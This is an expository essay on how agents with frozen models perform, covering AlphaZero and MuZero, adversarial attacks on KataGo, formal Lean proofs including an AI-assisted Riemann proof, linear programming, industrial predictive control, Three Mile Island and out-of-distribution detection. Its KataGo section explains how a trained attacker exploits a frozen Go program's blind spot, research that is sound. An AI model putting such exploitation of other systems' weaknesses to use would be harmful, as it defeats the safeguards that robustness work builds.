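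Chess has too many lines of play to search in full, so AlphaZero also has a neural network that looks at a position and estimates which moves are worth trying and who is likely to win. Before each move, the program plays out hundreds of lines in its model. At each point in a line, it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average result of the lines that have tried the move, P is the network's first estimate of how promising it is, n is the number of lines that have tried it, and N is the number that have passed through the position. The number c sets how much the program explores.

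Suppose c is 1.5 and 100 lines have passed through a position. Eighty included move A, which has a Q of 0.55 and a P of 0.6, so its score is 0.66. Only four included move B, which has a Q of 0.5 and a P of 0.1. Its score is 0.8, so the program tries B next. After each game, training adjusts the network to predict the final result and the moves that the search tried most often, and a better network improves the next search.

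In 2018 DeepMind reported that its program AlphaZero had played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, though it examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. Stockfish added a neural network in 2020 and has become much stronger since.

Neither the rules of the game nor AlphaZero's network weights change during a match. Freezing the rules does not hurt its play, because no revision to them could make its predictions of the next position more accurate.

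### Learning a model instead

DeepMind's next program, MuZero (2019), searches future moves without being given the rules for how they change the game. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers. Another part takes that list and a possible move, and produces a new list and a predicted reward. A third estimates the best moves and the likely winner from any such list. Training compares these predictions with what happened over the next five moves of real games. The numbers don't have to describe the board as long as they lead to the right predictions, an idea called value equivalence. MuZero is given the legal moves for the actual position on the board, but not for later positions in its search.

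MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it at Go. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games without being given their rules to use in its search.

AlphaZero and MuZero are unusually close to the matched pair needed to measure a loss of capability, because they share a search method and a training method and differ mainly in whether the model is given or learned. Their nearly equal results suggest that having the exact rules adds little to final strength in these games, though it saves the work of learning a model. MuZero could learn its model only because it played millions of games under the same rules, so it benefited from a stable task as much as AlphaZero did.

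### Nine changes to the rules of chess

Rules can also change openly, with time to prepare. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev et al., 2020) tests nine small changes to chess to see which would make good games. One bans castling. Others let pawns move sideways, count stalemate as a win, or let players capture their own pieces.

AlphaZero's existing variables were sufficient for all of these variants. It describes a move by the square a piece leaves and the direction and distance it travels, so its format could already express a pawn moving sideways. One variant forbids castling only for the first ten moves, which requires a move count, and AlphaZero's input already included one.

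The researchers still trained a new network from scratch for each variant, because the rules affect what a position is worth. They estimated that a rook is worth about 5.6 pawns in ordinary chess but only about 3 when pawns can move sideways, because the pawns become more useful. A program that kept the old network but searched with the new rules would find every legal move but misjudge many of the resulting positions. The researchers did not measure how many games such a program would lose, because each network trained and played under its own rules.

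### A perfect rulebook and a lost game

KataGo, an open-source Go program that searches in much the same way as AlphaZero, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) describes a second program trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

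In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker sets up a small group for KataGo to surround, then surrounds the resulting ring of KataGo's stones from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

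KataGo lost because its network's estimates were wrong, not because its ontology was missing anything. It could represent every stone in the ring, and its rules predicted the capture perfectly in any line of play that reached it. The network's estimates guide the search and replace the part of the game that the search doesn't reach. In AlphaZero's formula, if the network gives an untried saving move a P of 0.001, the move gets a bonus of only 0.015 after 100 lines. After 10,000 lines the bonus is 0.15, so a longer search is more likely to find the move. The attacker won less often when KataGo searched more, but could still win when KataGo searched ten million lines per move.

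KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers retrained an earlier attacker against the version of May 2024, and it learned a new attack that used a larger, more oblong ring. It won 56 percent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 lines per move. The original attack had won more often against an undefended network, so the new training had reduced the weakness but not removed it. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a network with a different architecture, but newly trained attackers beat both.

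Freezing made the weakness easier to exploit, because the attacker could practise against an opponent that never learned from its defeats. A human professional who lost two games to the same trick would probably start watching for rings. A full freeze can therefore greatly reduce an agent's performance even in a closed game if an opponent has time to study it, though a poker program that plays an equilibrium strategy is protected against this. The loss comes from freezing the agent's judgement of positions, so it would remain even if the agent could change its model of the rules.

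### New concepts in a fixed language

Mathematics is less obviously closed than Go because mathematicians keep inventing concepts, but they can work in a language whose rules never change. In Lean, a programming language for writing definitions and proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Most work in Lean also relies on the same three standard axioms.

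In one example, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, defines a whole number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k, and then proves that the square of an odd number is odd. The theorem can also be stated without the word "odd", as "if n = 2k + 1 for some k, then n × n = 2m + 1 for some m". Both versions have the same proof, which sets m = 2k² + 2k.

Anyone can remove a defined word from a proof in this way, by replacing it with its definition wherever it occurs. So if a theorem does not contain the word "odd", and someone proves it with the help of that word, a proof without the word must also exist. Logicians call such an addition to a language conservative, because it adds no new theorems about the old terms. (Lean also lets users define new types of object, under a general scheme that is part of its fixed rules.)

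A fixed base language therefore doesn't limit the useful vocabulary people can define, but its axioms limit what they can prove. For example, mathematicians can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets, from the usual axioms of mathematics, and adding definitions won't change that. Few mathematicians meet such questions in their research.

### How much a definition can save

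Definitions do not make new theorems provable, but they can make proofs much shorter. The exact results are about lemmas, intermediate statements that a mathematician proves once and then uses. In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that any proof in pure logic can be rewritten without lemmas, using only statements assembled from pieces of the theorem itself. Logicians call this cut elimination because they call the step that uses a lemma a "cut".

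In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found theorems for which the rewriting makes the proofs enormously longer. A simplified version of Orevkov's construction needs only addition and powers of 2. In it, we know only two facts about which numbers are "reachable": 0 is reachable, and if x is reachable, so is x + 1. A direct proof that 65,536 is reachable has to use the second fact 65,536 times.

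Now define a new concept. A number x is "good" if adding 2^x to any reachable number always gives a reachable number. We can prove the same two facts about good numbers:

- 0 is good, because adding 2^0 = 1 to a reachable number gives a reachable number.
- If x is good, so is x + 1, because adding 2^(x+1) is the same as adding 2^x twice.

The same two facts hold for good numbers as for reachable ones, so we can repeat the definition one level up. A number x is good at level 2 if adding 2^x to any good number gives a good number. Higher levels are defined the same way, and the same short proof works for each.

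With five levels, 0 is good at level 5. Adding 2^0 to 0 then shows that 1 is good at level 4, and in the same way 2 is good at level 3, 4 at level 2 and 16 at level 1. So 2^16 = 65,536 is reachable, and five definitions have replaced 65,536 steps of adding 1. With a sixth definition, 2^65,536 is reachable. That number has 19,729 digits, and no physical computer could reach it by adding 1.

How much a ban on new terms would lengthen a proof depends on what it forbids. If it forbids only the names, a mathematician must write out each concept in full. Each definition mentions the previous one twice, so the sixth contains 64 copies of "reachable". That is tedious but possible, whereas a chain of thirty would need more than a billion copies. If the ban also forbids intermediate statements about the concepts, even written out in full, the proof has to go back to adding 1 each time.

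Statman and Orevkov chose their theorems to make the difference as large as possible, so we can't infer from their results how much longer ordinary proofs would become. The best evidence for that comes from large proofs of theorems that people wanted to prove.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,511 steps

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A schoolchild knows every term in it, but Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof relies on concepts that don't appear in the theorem: elliptic curves, which are given by a certain kind of cubic equation, and modular forms, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry. The proof uses a supposed solution to build an elliptic curve, then shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form of a kind that doesn't exist.

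In August 2026 a team of Claude agents took 11 days to write a complete version of this argument in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents defined concepts, proved intermediate theorems about them and used those to prove harder ones. The result contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and some 13 million lines of code, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Humans wrote no mathematics in the run except the one-line statement of the goal, though the agents built on existing libraries.

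Most of the agents' concepts were new to Lean but not to mathematics, since the agents followed a published simplification of Wiles's proof. The project provides a measure of how much intermediate vocabulary a simple statement can require. By the replacement argument, a proof with none of the defined terms exists in Lean's base language. But nobody would want to write out that version, because the actual proof already has about 18 lemmas for every theorem, and its theorems depend on one another in long chains.

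Besides having the right concepts, the agents also had to find and reuse them. In the first attempts, they lost track of one another's work and stopped collaborating effectively. The run succeeded after the team moved to a platform that mapped the dependencies between theorems and included a searchable description of each in ordinary language. Lean users benefit in a similar way from its shared library, Mathlib. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) notes that objects and lemmas coded for the prime number theorem remain available to later users.

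### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, in the form of a Lean library of about 17 million lines.

Mathlib already had the vocabulary needed to state the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that gave Mathlib its theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities used that statement to check the proof, according to their declaration, which the Chinese news site IT之家 reprinted in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). They made a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's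 library proves exactly that statement. The library's conclusion therefore uses only terms Mathlib already had, whatever else the library defines.

Earlier in 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The accounts so far fit the second better. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge traces the argument to Sergei Stepanov's proof of a similar result for function fields, a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov used objects that vanish many times over at the same point, which have no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated them with a long chain of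 theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since explained the basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* says the proof connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and constructs objects divisible by so much that they conflict with a limit on their size. Elliptic curves, theta functions and theta lifts are all older than the proof. These accounts therefore describe new constructions and a new combination of known concepts, but no new basic kind of object. The Lean code must still define its own constructions before proving anything about them.

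On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Better definitions don't account for all of the reduction. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge acknowledges the first version contained many unnecessary developments. The same team's more readable version is longer, at about 300,000 lines.

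Axiom Math, a company that works on formal proofs, later adapted the method to a wider family of zeta functions, but its proof adds three axioms that stand for theorems in the published literature. Unlike a definition, which can always be replaced by what it abbreviates, an axiom that misstates a theorem could make a false conclusion provable, so someone has to compare the three axioms with the published theorems.

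### What a checker cannot check

Lean's rules are fixed, but the program that applies them can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since patched, that made Lean display a bogus few-line proof of the theorem as checked. The usual protection is to run several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann proof also came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

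Running more checkers doesn't help if the formal statement is the wrong one. A proof about a slightly different function from Riemann's would pass every check. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* makes this point about Lean. Experts in number theory therefore had to compare Mathlib's statement with what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. That comparison is outside the closed task, but in mathematics it is usually quick, because the statement is only a few lines long and experts agree on what it should mean.

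### The cheapest feed

Many businesses use a similar method, although they have no such agreed statement of their problems. They describe part of their work as a closed mathematical problem, then have a computer find the best solution. The most common form is a linear program, in which both the cost and the limits on the plan are sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers.

Take a farmer who mixes maize and soybean meal into chicken feed. Maize costs $200 a tonne and is 8 percent protein, and soybean meal costs $400 a tonne and is 44 percent protein. The feed must be at least 17 percent protein. If m and s are the shares of maize and soybean meal, the problem is to minimize

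200m + 400s

subject to m + s = 1, 8m + 44s ≥ 17, and neither share being negative. The cheapest mix has as little soybean meal as the protein limit allows, which is a quarter, and costs $250 a tonne.

Solving a linear program also proves that no better plan exists. In this example, every possible mix costs $155.56 plus $5.56 for each percentage point of protein, so nothing with 17 percent protein can cost less than $250. At the same prices, peas with 23 percent protein would be worth adding only if they cost less than about $283 a tonne. Solvers provide the same kind of guarantee for real problems, which can have millions of variables.

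### Routes for delivery vans

Route planning is harder because the plan has to put stops in order. A UPS driver in the United States makes about 120 stops a day, which can be ordered in roughly 10^198 ways. The company's route planner, ORION, therefore uses approximate search methods, which find good routes without proving that they are the best.

UPS finished introducing ORION on about 55,000 US routes in 2016. It estimated that the system saved 100 million miles of driving and $300 million to $400 million a year. That is about seven miles per route per working day. The estimated financial savings equaled about 0.5% to 0.7% of the company's 2016 revenue of about $61 billion.

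These are UPS's own estimates, but they concern vans on real roads, so they are better evidence than the low cost a solver calculates for its plan. They also show the value of searching well with a given set of variables, since the drivers ORION advised were already experienced. But UPS did not compare ORION with a planner that could add its own variables, so we cannot tell from the savings how much the fixed list limited them. Drivers could also deal with problems that ORION had no way to represent, such as a closed street or a loose dog.

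### When the numbers are slightly wrong

The best solution to a linear program usually lies at the edge of what its limits allow, which leaves no room for error. If the maize is 7.9 percent protein instead of 8, the farmer's mix has 16.925 percent protein and fails the requirement. That shortfall is tiny, but it can be much larger when a limit applies to the difference between two big numbers. For example, a plan might have 100,000 litres flowing into a tank each day and 99,900 flowing out, with at least 100 required to remain. If the true inflow is 0.1 percent lower than planned, nothing remains.

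In a study published in 2000, Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski investigated how common this is in 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection that includes many problems from industry. They assumed that a coefficient such as 15.79081 was probably an estimate and a coefficient of 1 was probably exact, then made small random changes to the estimates. In 13 of the 90 problems, changes of 0.01 percent could make the original optimal plan miss one of its requirements by 50 percent or more.

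They also found a remedy, which is to look for the best plan that still works when the numbers vary within a stated range. In the NETLIB problems, such plans were almost as good as the original ones. Suppose either of the farmer's protein figures could be off by up to 1 percent of its value, slightly less than the 1.25 percent error in the maize above. The safe mix then contains about 25.5 percent soybean meal instead of 25 and costs about a dollar more per tonne.

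This remedy covers errors in numbers already in the model. Maize can also carry aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, and the farmer's program has no variable for it. If the cheapest maize on the market is cheap because it is mouldy, the solver will recommend it and correctly prove that no other mix meets the stated requirements for less. Widening the range around the protein figures would not protect the chickens. Somebody has to test the maize for aflatoxin and add a limit on it to the program.

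## Operating experience in industrial control

An oil refinery solves a problem similar to the farmer's linear program for mixing chicken feed, but the farmer solves it once, while the refinery solves it about every minute and measures the result each time before solving it again. The model behind these calculations often keeps the same variables and parameters for years. Refineries, chemical plants and power stations therefore have decades of experience with something close to a full freeze of the model.

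### Plan, move, measure, repeat

Engineers commonly use model predictive control to run industrial plants. Shell, the oil company, first applied a version of it in 1973 (Qin and Badgwell, 2003, *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*). To build the model, engineers test the plant around the clock for up to 15 days. They change each input, such as the opening of a fuel valve, 8 to 15 times and record how each output, such as a temperature, responds. Then they fit a formula that predicts the outputs from the recent inputs.

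Suppose a furnace is 10 degrees too cool. The controller predicts the temperature over the next half-hour for different sequences of valve movements, and picks the sequence that keeps the temperature closest to the target without breaking any limits. The best plan might be to open the valve by 3 percent now and close it by 1 percent in each of the next two minutes. The controller makes only the first move. A minute later it measures the temperature and makes a new plan, which may not include the rest of the old one. This limits the harm from a wrong prediction, because the controller acts on it for only a minute before a measurement shows the error.

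Accurate control is worth money because plants often earn the most when they run near a limit, such as the highest temperature a pipe can stand. If the temperature swings by 10 degrees, operators have to set the target at least 10 degrees below the limit. If it swings by 3, they can set the target 7 degrees higher. A model that no longer matches the plant can therefore cost money long before it causes an accident.

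### A term for whatever the model leaves out

A controller also needs a way to use the gap between its prediction and the measurement. Most of the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed calculate

b = measured output − predicted output

and add b to all later predictions. This amounts to supposing that something unknown has shifted the output by a fixed amount and will keep doing so. The value of b is the same whether the cause is a worn valve, a colder delivery of oil or something no engineer has thought of. *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) describes adding a disturbance term of this general kind as the most standard remedy for a mismatch between model and plant.

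Suppose that in the model the output equals the input, but the real output is 0.8 times the input. The target is 10. The controller sets the input to 10 and gets 8. Without a correction, it would keep getting 8. With the correction, b is 8 − 10 = −2, so the controller raises the input to 12 and gets 9.6. Now b is 9.6 − 12 = −2.4, and the next input is 12.4.

The table compares this plant with one whose response is reversed, so that the output is −0.5 times the input. The controller and its model are the same in both cases.

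| Step | Input (0.8 plant) | Output | Error | Input (−0.5 plant) | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 | −5 | 15 |
| 2 | 12 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 25 | −12.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 9.92 | 0.08 | 47.5 | −23.75 | 33.75 |
| 4 | 12.48 | 9.984 | 0.016 | 81.25 | −40.625 | 50.625 |

In the first plant, each correction removes four-fifths of the remaining error. In the second, each correction pushes the output further from the target, so the next correction is larger.

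Engineers call the change in output per unit of input the gain. If r is the true gain divided by the modelled gain, then

next error = (1 − r) × current error,

so the error shrinks only if r is between 0 and 2. That is a generous range. A plant that responds at a tenth of the expected strength still reaches its target, though the error falls by only a tenth at each step. Above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the last, but engineers can cure this by applying only part of the correction. If r is 3 and the controller corrects for half the gap, the error halves each time.

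The reversed plant still diverges under weaker corrections, only more slowly. In general, feedback that accumulates corrections in this way will work on a stable plant with one input and one output if it is gentle enough and has the right sign (Ryan and Townley, 1999).

### Errors that feedback does not absorb

The effect of a control input can change sign in ordinary equipment. If a burner has too little air, adding more makes the flame hotter because more of the fuel burns, but if it already has plenty, adding more makes the flame cooler. A controller that adjusts the air and measures only the temperature will adjust it in the right direction in one condition and the wrong direction in the other. Refitting the gain won't help if the burner keeps switching between the two. The controller needs an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a variable for its reading.

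A delay can do harm even when the model's gain is exactly right. Suppose the output equals the input, as the model predicts, but arrives one step late. To reach a target of 10, the controller raises the input to 10, measures an output of 0, and raises the input to 20 before the first change has taken effect. The output then runs 0, 10, 20, 20, 10, 0 and repeats. If the controller corrects for only half the gap at each step, the swings die away. *Model Life Extension for Continuous Process* (2023) notes that engineers may have to redesign a controller if the delay in a plant changes. In chip factories, where measurements often arrive after later steps have begun, *On the stability of MIMO EWMA run to run controllers* finds that delay combined with an inaccurate model can make control unstable.

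Tanks need a different correction. Suppose a tank leaks 1 unit a minute and its model has no leak. Each minute the controller adds enough liquid to reach the target of 10, and by the next measurement the level is back to 9. The level stays 1 unit too low because the correction treats the error as a fixed shift, but the leak lowers the level again every minute. Adding a term for an unknown steady flow to the model fixes this, but someone has to add it. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) proposes a controller with a constant output correction and still has to exclude plants that accumulate their inputs as a tank does, because the data could not separate the disturbance from the accumulation.

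Qin and Badgwell point out that designers also can't add more terms for unknown disturbances than there are measured outputs. A controller with two thermometers can track at most two such disturbances.

Feedback can even hide a loss. Suppose a plant can heat a tank with steam at $2 a degree or gas at $3, and the controller chooses the cheaper. Then scale builds up in the steam pipes and halves the steam's effect, so steam really costs $4 a degree. Because r is 0.5, the correction still keeps the temperature on target by using more steam, and an engineer who looked only at the temperature would find nothing wrong. But the correction shifts only the predictions, not the modelled gains, so the controller keeps choosing steam and the plant pays a third more than it needs to. The full freeze therefore causes a lasting loss of capability, which refitting one number, the modelled steam gain, would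 remove.

### How controllers age

Engineers usually fit the model when they commission the controller, and mismatches between model and plant develop afterwards as equipment and operating conditions change, according to *Model maintenance for Industrial Process Control* (Gugaliya, Ramprasad and colleagues). *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) cites a Japanese survey, published in 2010, in which a third of the users called responding to deteriorating performance a major problem.

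In the early 2000s, Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* put the engineering cost of refitting at $250 to $1,000 for each model linking one input to one output. A controller with 20 inputs and 30 outputs could need up to 600 of these models, which would cost $150,000 to $600,000, not counting the disruption from the tests. Later software made testing faster. Forbes and colleagues describe a test at a Saudi Aramco refinery that moved seven inputs at once while the controller kept running and finished in about four days.

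Forbes and colleagues report that engineers typically check the models every month to every quarter, but give no usual interval for refitting. Saudi Aramco had more than 100 predictive controllers at 20 sites, overseen by a small central group of specialists. Software could already estimate a new model and load it into a running controller, but engineers still examined the important changes first and tried to find what in the plant had caused them. Forbes and colleagues add that most chemical processes change too slowly and too seldom to need fast automatic adaptation. This is some of the best evidence that freezing the models completely between refits does little harm in such plants, since their owners could buy adaptive tools and many saw no pressing need for them.

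Most of the numbers come from companies that sell the technology. Qin and Badgwell counted more than 4,600 applications of predictive control by the end of 1999, over twice as many as five years earlier. Vendors supplied the figures and decided for themselves what counted as an application, and Badgwell worked for one of the vendors. The count also doesn't show how many applications were still running well.

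Desborough and Miller report much worse results. As many as 30 percent of predictive controllers were out of use, and operators had restricted a similar number so tightly that they had almost no effect. They also present data on 26,000 simpler controllers, which react to the error without an explicit model. About a third performed acceptably, and 36 percent were under manual control or stuck at a limit for much of the time, some of them for good reasons. But Desborough and Miller both worked for Honeywell, which sold services for finding and fixing badly performing controllers, so they had a commercial interest in reporting poor performance. Their customers said that problems with predictive control usually came from difficulties in operating the plant rather than from a mismatched model or poor tuning. The failures are therefore weak evidence about the harm caused by freezing.

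### Learned control of cooling

In buildings and data centres, machine learning can supply both the model and the strategy. Google reported in 2016 that following a neural network's recommendations had cut its energy use for data-centre cooling by 40 percent. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers later criticised the claim for a lack of peer review and reproducibility. It also cites a 2025 study that reported savings of 14 to 21 percent in a working data centre, using a controller trained on past records instead of by trial and error.

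Commercial buildings are harder because the demand for cooling changes with the number of people inside. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live tests of a learned controller in two such buildings. In 2022, the researchers reported savings of about 9 percent in one and 13 percent in the other. The controller chose twelve temperature and flow settings and switched equipment on and off. It could guarantee that its own actions stayed within set limits, such as the lowest water temperature it could request, but it could only predict whether future sensor readings would stay within theirs. The survey treats the result as two field experiments, not as evidence of wide or lasting use.

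Designers usually put fixed limits on a learned controller's actions. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), if the controller selects an unsafe action, the system replaces it with the nearest safe one. For example, if the controller sets the air temperature to 29°C and the limit is 27°C, the equipment delivers air at 27°C. Engineers also test each new strategy on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the data centre, before using it on real machines. Both precautions depend on a list of variables someone wrote in advance. If the twin has no variable for clogged air filters, a strategy that overheats the servers when the filters clog can pass the test.

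The evidence is thinner than the number of papers suggests. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that deployment has not kept up with the algorithms, and that researchers rarely connect accurate predictions to actual energy savings. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. This could happen if, for example, a few test rooms draw cool air from neighbouring rooms, whose extra energy use nobody counts.

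Even if the 14 percent figure is accurate, it measures the gain over the old control system. Like UPS's savings from ORION, it doesn't show the loss from using a fixed model.

### Plasma control

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic coils to hold a plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, away from its walls. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had shaped the plasma in a Swiss tokamak by adjusting 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The network had learned in a simulator and didn't change during the experiments.

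*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) extended the approach to DIII-D, a larger machine in San Diego. Conventional systems first work out the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements and then use simplified linear models to correct it. The learned controller computed commands directly from the measurements. It reached its targets in the first discharge without further tuning and kept control through sudden changes in the plasma.

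Although the task was magnetic, the researchers found that control was much better when the simulator also reproduced how the plasma's kinetic properties, such as temperature and density, changed over time. They could add those variables because plasma physicists already knew about them.

The method has spread quickly. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites similar work for the EAST and HL-3 tokamaks in China and KSTAR in South Korea, and *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) demonstrates a related technique on Britain's MAST Upgrade. Predictive control was applied to plasma shape late, and *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) cites a 2025 paper as the first experimental demonstration.

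These are impressive results for frozen controllers, since a plasma can escape control in a fraction of a second. But a discharge on DIII-D lasts only seconds, and scientists can study the data and change the controller before the next one. Research groups also choose which discharges to report. A power station would have to control its plasma for months while the walls and sensors aged.

### Who reopens the model

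A plant can change how it is controlled even though its controller is fixed. According to Qin and Badgwell, some predictive controllers switch off if a critical sensor fails and return control to simpler systems and human operators. If a less important sensor fails, the software may use the model's prediction in place of the missing measurement and continue without feedback on that variable. These checks catch readings outside set limits, but in 2003 most products did not detect a sensor that had drifted but still gave a believable value.

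Operators also intervene. Forbes and colleagues warn that an operator who doesn't understand what the controller is doing may turn it off for the rest of the shift. Some of these interventions are mistakes, because a controller balancing many variables can make a correct move that looks wrong. Saudi Aramco sites that trained their operators in the basics of predictive control made clearly better use of it.

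Separate safety systems shut down equipment when a pressure or temperature passes a fixed limit. This works even when the cause of the model's failure is unknown, because the safety system only has to end the task, not complete it. Engineers can then look for the cause and, if necessary, install a sensor or add a variable. The good record of industrial control therefore reflects both frozen controllers and the people who revise them. Nobody runs a refinery without those people, so the record doesn't show how much worse a controller would do alone.

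### Three Mile Island

People may also lack the variable they need. At four in the morning on March 28, 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel kept giving off heat. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and should have closed after a few seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

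*The Need For Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, found that a light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close a valve, not whether the valve had closed. The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year before the accident.

The operators also had no direct measurement of the water covering the reactor core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so a water-level instrument seemed unnecessary. Operators judged the amount of water in the reactor by the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls the pressure. But once water in the reactor began to boil, steam pushed water into the pressurizer, and the level there rose while the reactor was losing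 water.

The effect was like the reversed plant in the table. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators saw the high level, concluded there was too much water, and cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. That let more water boil, which seemed to confirm their wrong conclusion. Much of the core was uncovered and severely damaged, though the average radiation dose to people nearby was less than that from a chest X-ray.

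The missing measurement only partly explains the accident. The pipe below the relief valve was unusually hot, the pressure was falling, and water was collecting on the floor of the containment building. A well-trained crew might have inferred the leak from these signs, but the President's Commission judged the operators' training to be greatly deficient, and they had to deal with more than 100 alarms. The Commission also concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the emergency pumps. In this case a fixed automatic response would have done better than the operators, who overrode it because they were working from a wrong model of the plant.

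Others had corrected that model before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps because the pressurizer level was rising. Nothing serious happened, because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, warned in an internal memo that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel. No new instructions reached Three Mile Island in the 13 months between the memo and the accident. Afterwards the industry improved its instruments and operator training, and set up programmes to share operating experience between plants.

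## Field evidence from machine vision, driving and robots

Unlike engineers at a refinery, who control what flows into it, people who net insects from a stream can't control which kinds they collect. The stream-health project that Dietterich describes needed a count of each kind of insect, because the mix of species shows what pollutants have been in the water. Its classifier had learned only 54 groups, far fewer than live in American streams, so it also had to detect specimens from outside those groups.

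In 2011 the equal error rate for flagging insects from unlisted groups was about 20 percent. This means that at the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the program wrongly flagged about 20 percent of insects from listed groups and missed about 20 percent of those from unlisted groups. With a stricter threshold, the program would wrongly flag more insects but miss fewer.

Suppose a net brings up 1,000 insects, half of them from unlisted groups. The program flags 400 of the unlisted insects and 100 of the listed ones, and someone has to identify those 500 by hand. It names the other 500, but 100 of them come from unlisted groups, so a fifth of the names are wrong even if the program never confuses two of its 54 groups. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until someone solved this problem.

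### How a classifier measures unfamiliarity

Most image classifiers first turn a picture into several hundred numbers called features, each of which responds to some visual pattern. They then add up the features for each class, using weights learned in training:

ℓ_k = Σ_j w_kj z_j,

where z_j is the strength of feature j, w_kj is its weight for class k, and ℓ_k is the class's score, or logit. Finally, the program converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

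Those probabilities don't reliably show whether an object is unfamiliar, because they only compare the listed classes with one another. Suppose a classifier's only classes are elephant, dog and cat, and its elephant logit is 3 × trunk + 2 × tusks + 2 × large ears. A clear photograph of an elephant activates all three features at a strength of 1, which gives a logit of 7. A tapir's short snout activates only the trunk feature, at 0.3, which gives 0.9. If the tapir's logits for dog and cat are both −2, the classifier still assigns elephant a probability of 90 percent.

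A simple remedy is to flag an image if the highest logit itself falls below a threshold, such as 4. This rule catches the tapir. It misses Dietterich's example of an elephant with wings, because the trunk, tusks and ears still add up to 7 and wings don't affect the elephant logit. It also wrongly flags an ordinary elephant behind a tree with only its ears showing, because its logit is only 2.

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that such detectors generally respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. To test this, they first identified the features that depended on the main object in each photograph by blurring the object and leaving the background sharp. They then showed the network objects from classes missing from its training. Nearly all the variation in the unfamiliarity scores came from features that normally respond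 to a known object and count as evidence for its class. When those features stayed weak, the score marked the object as new.

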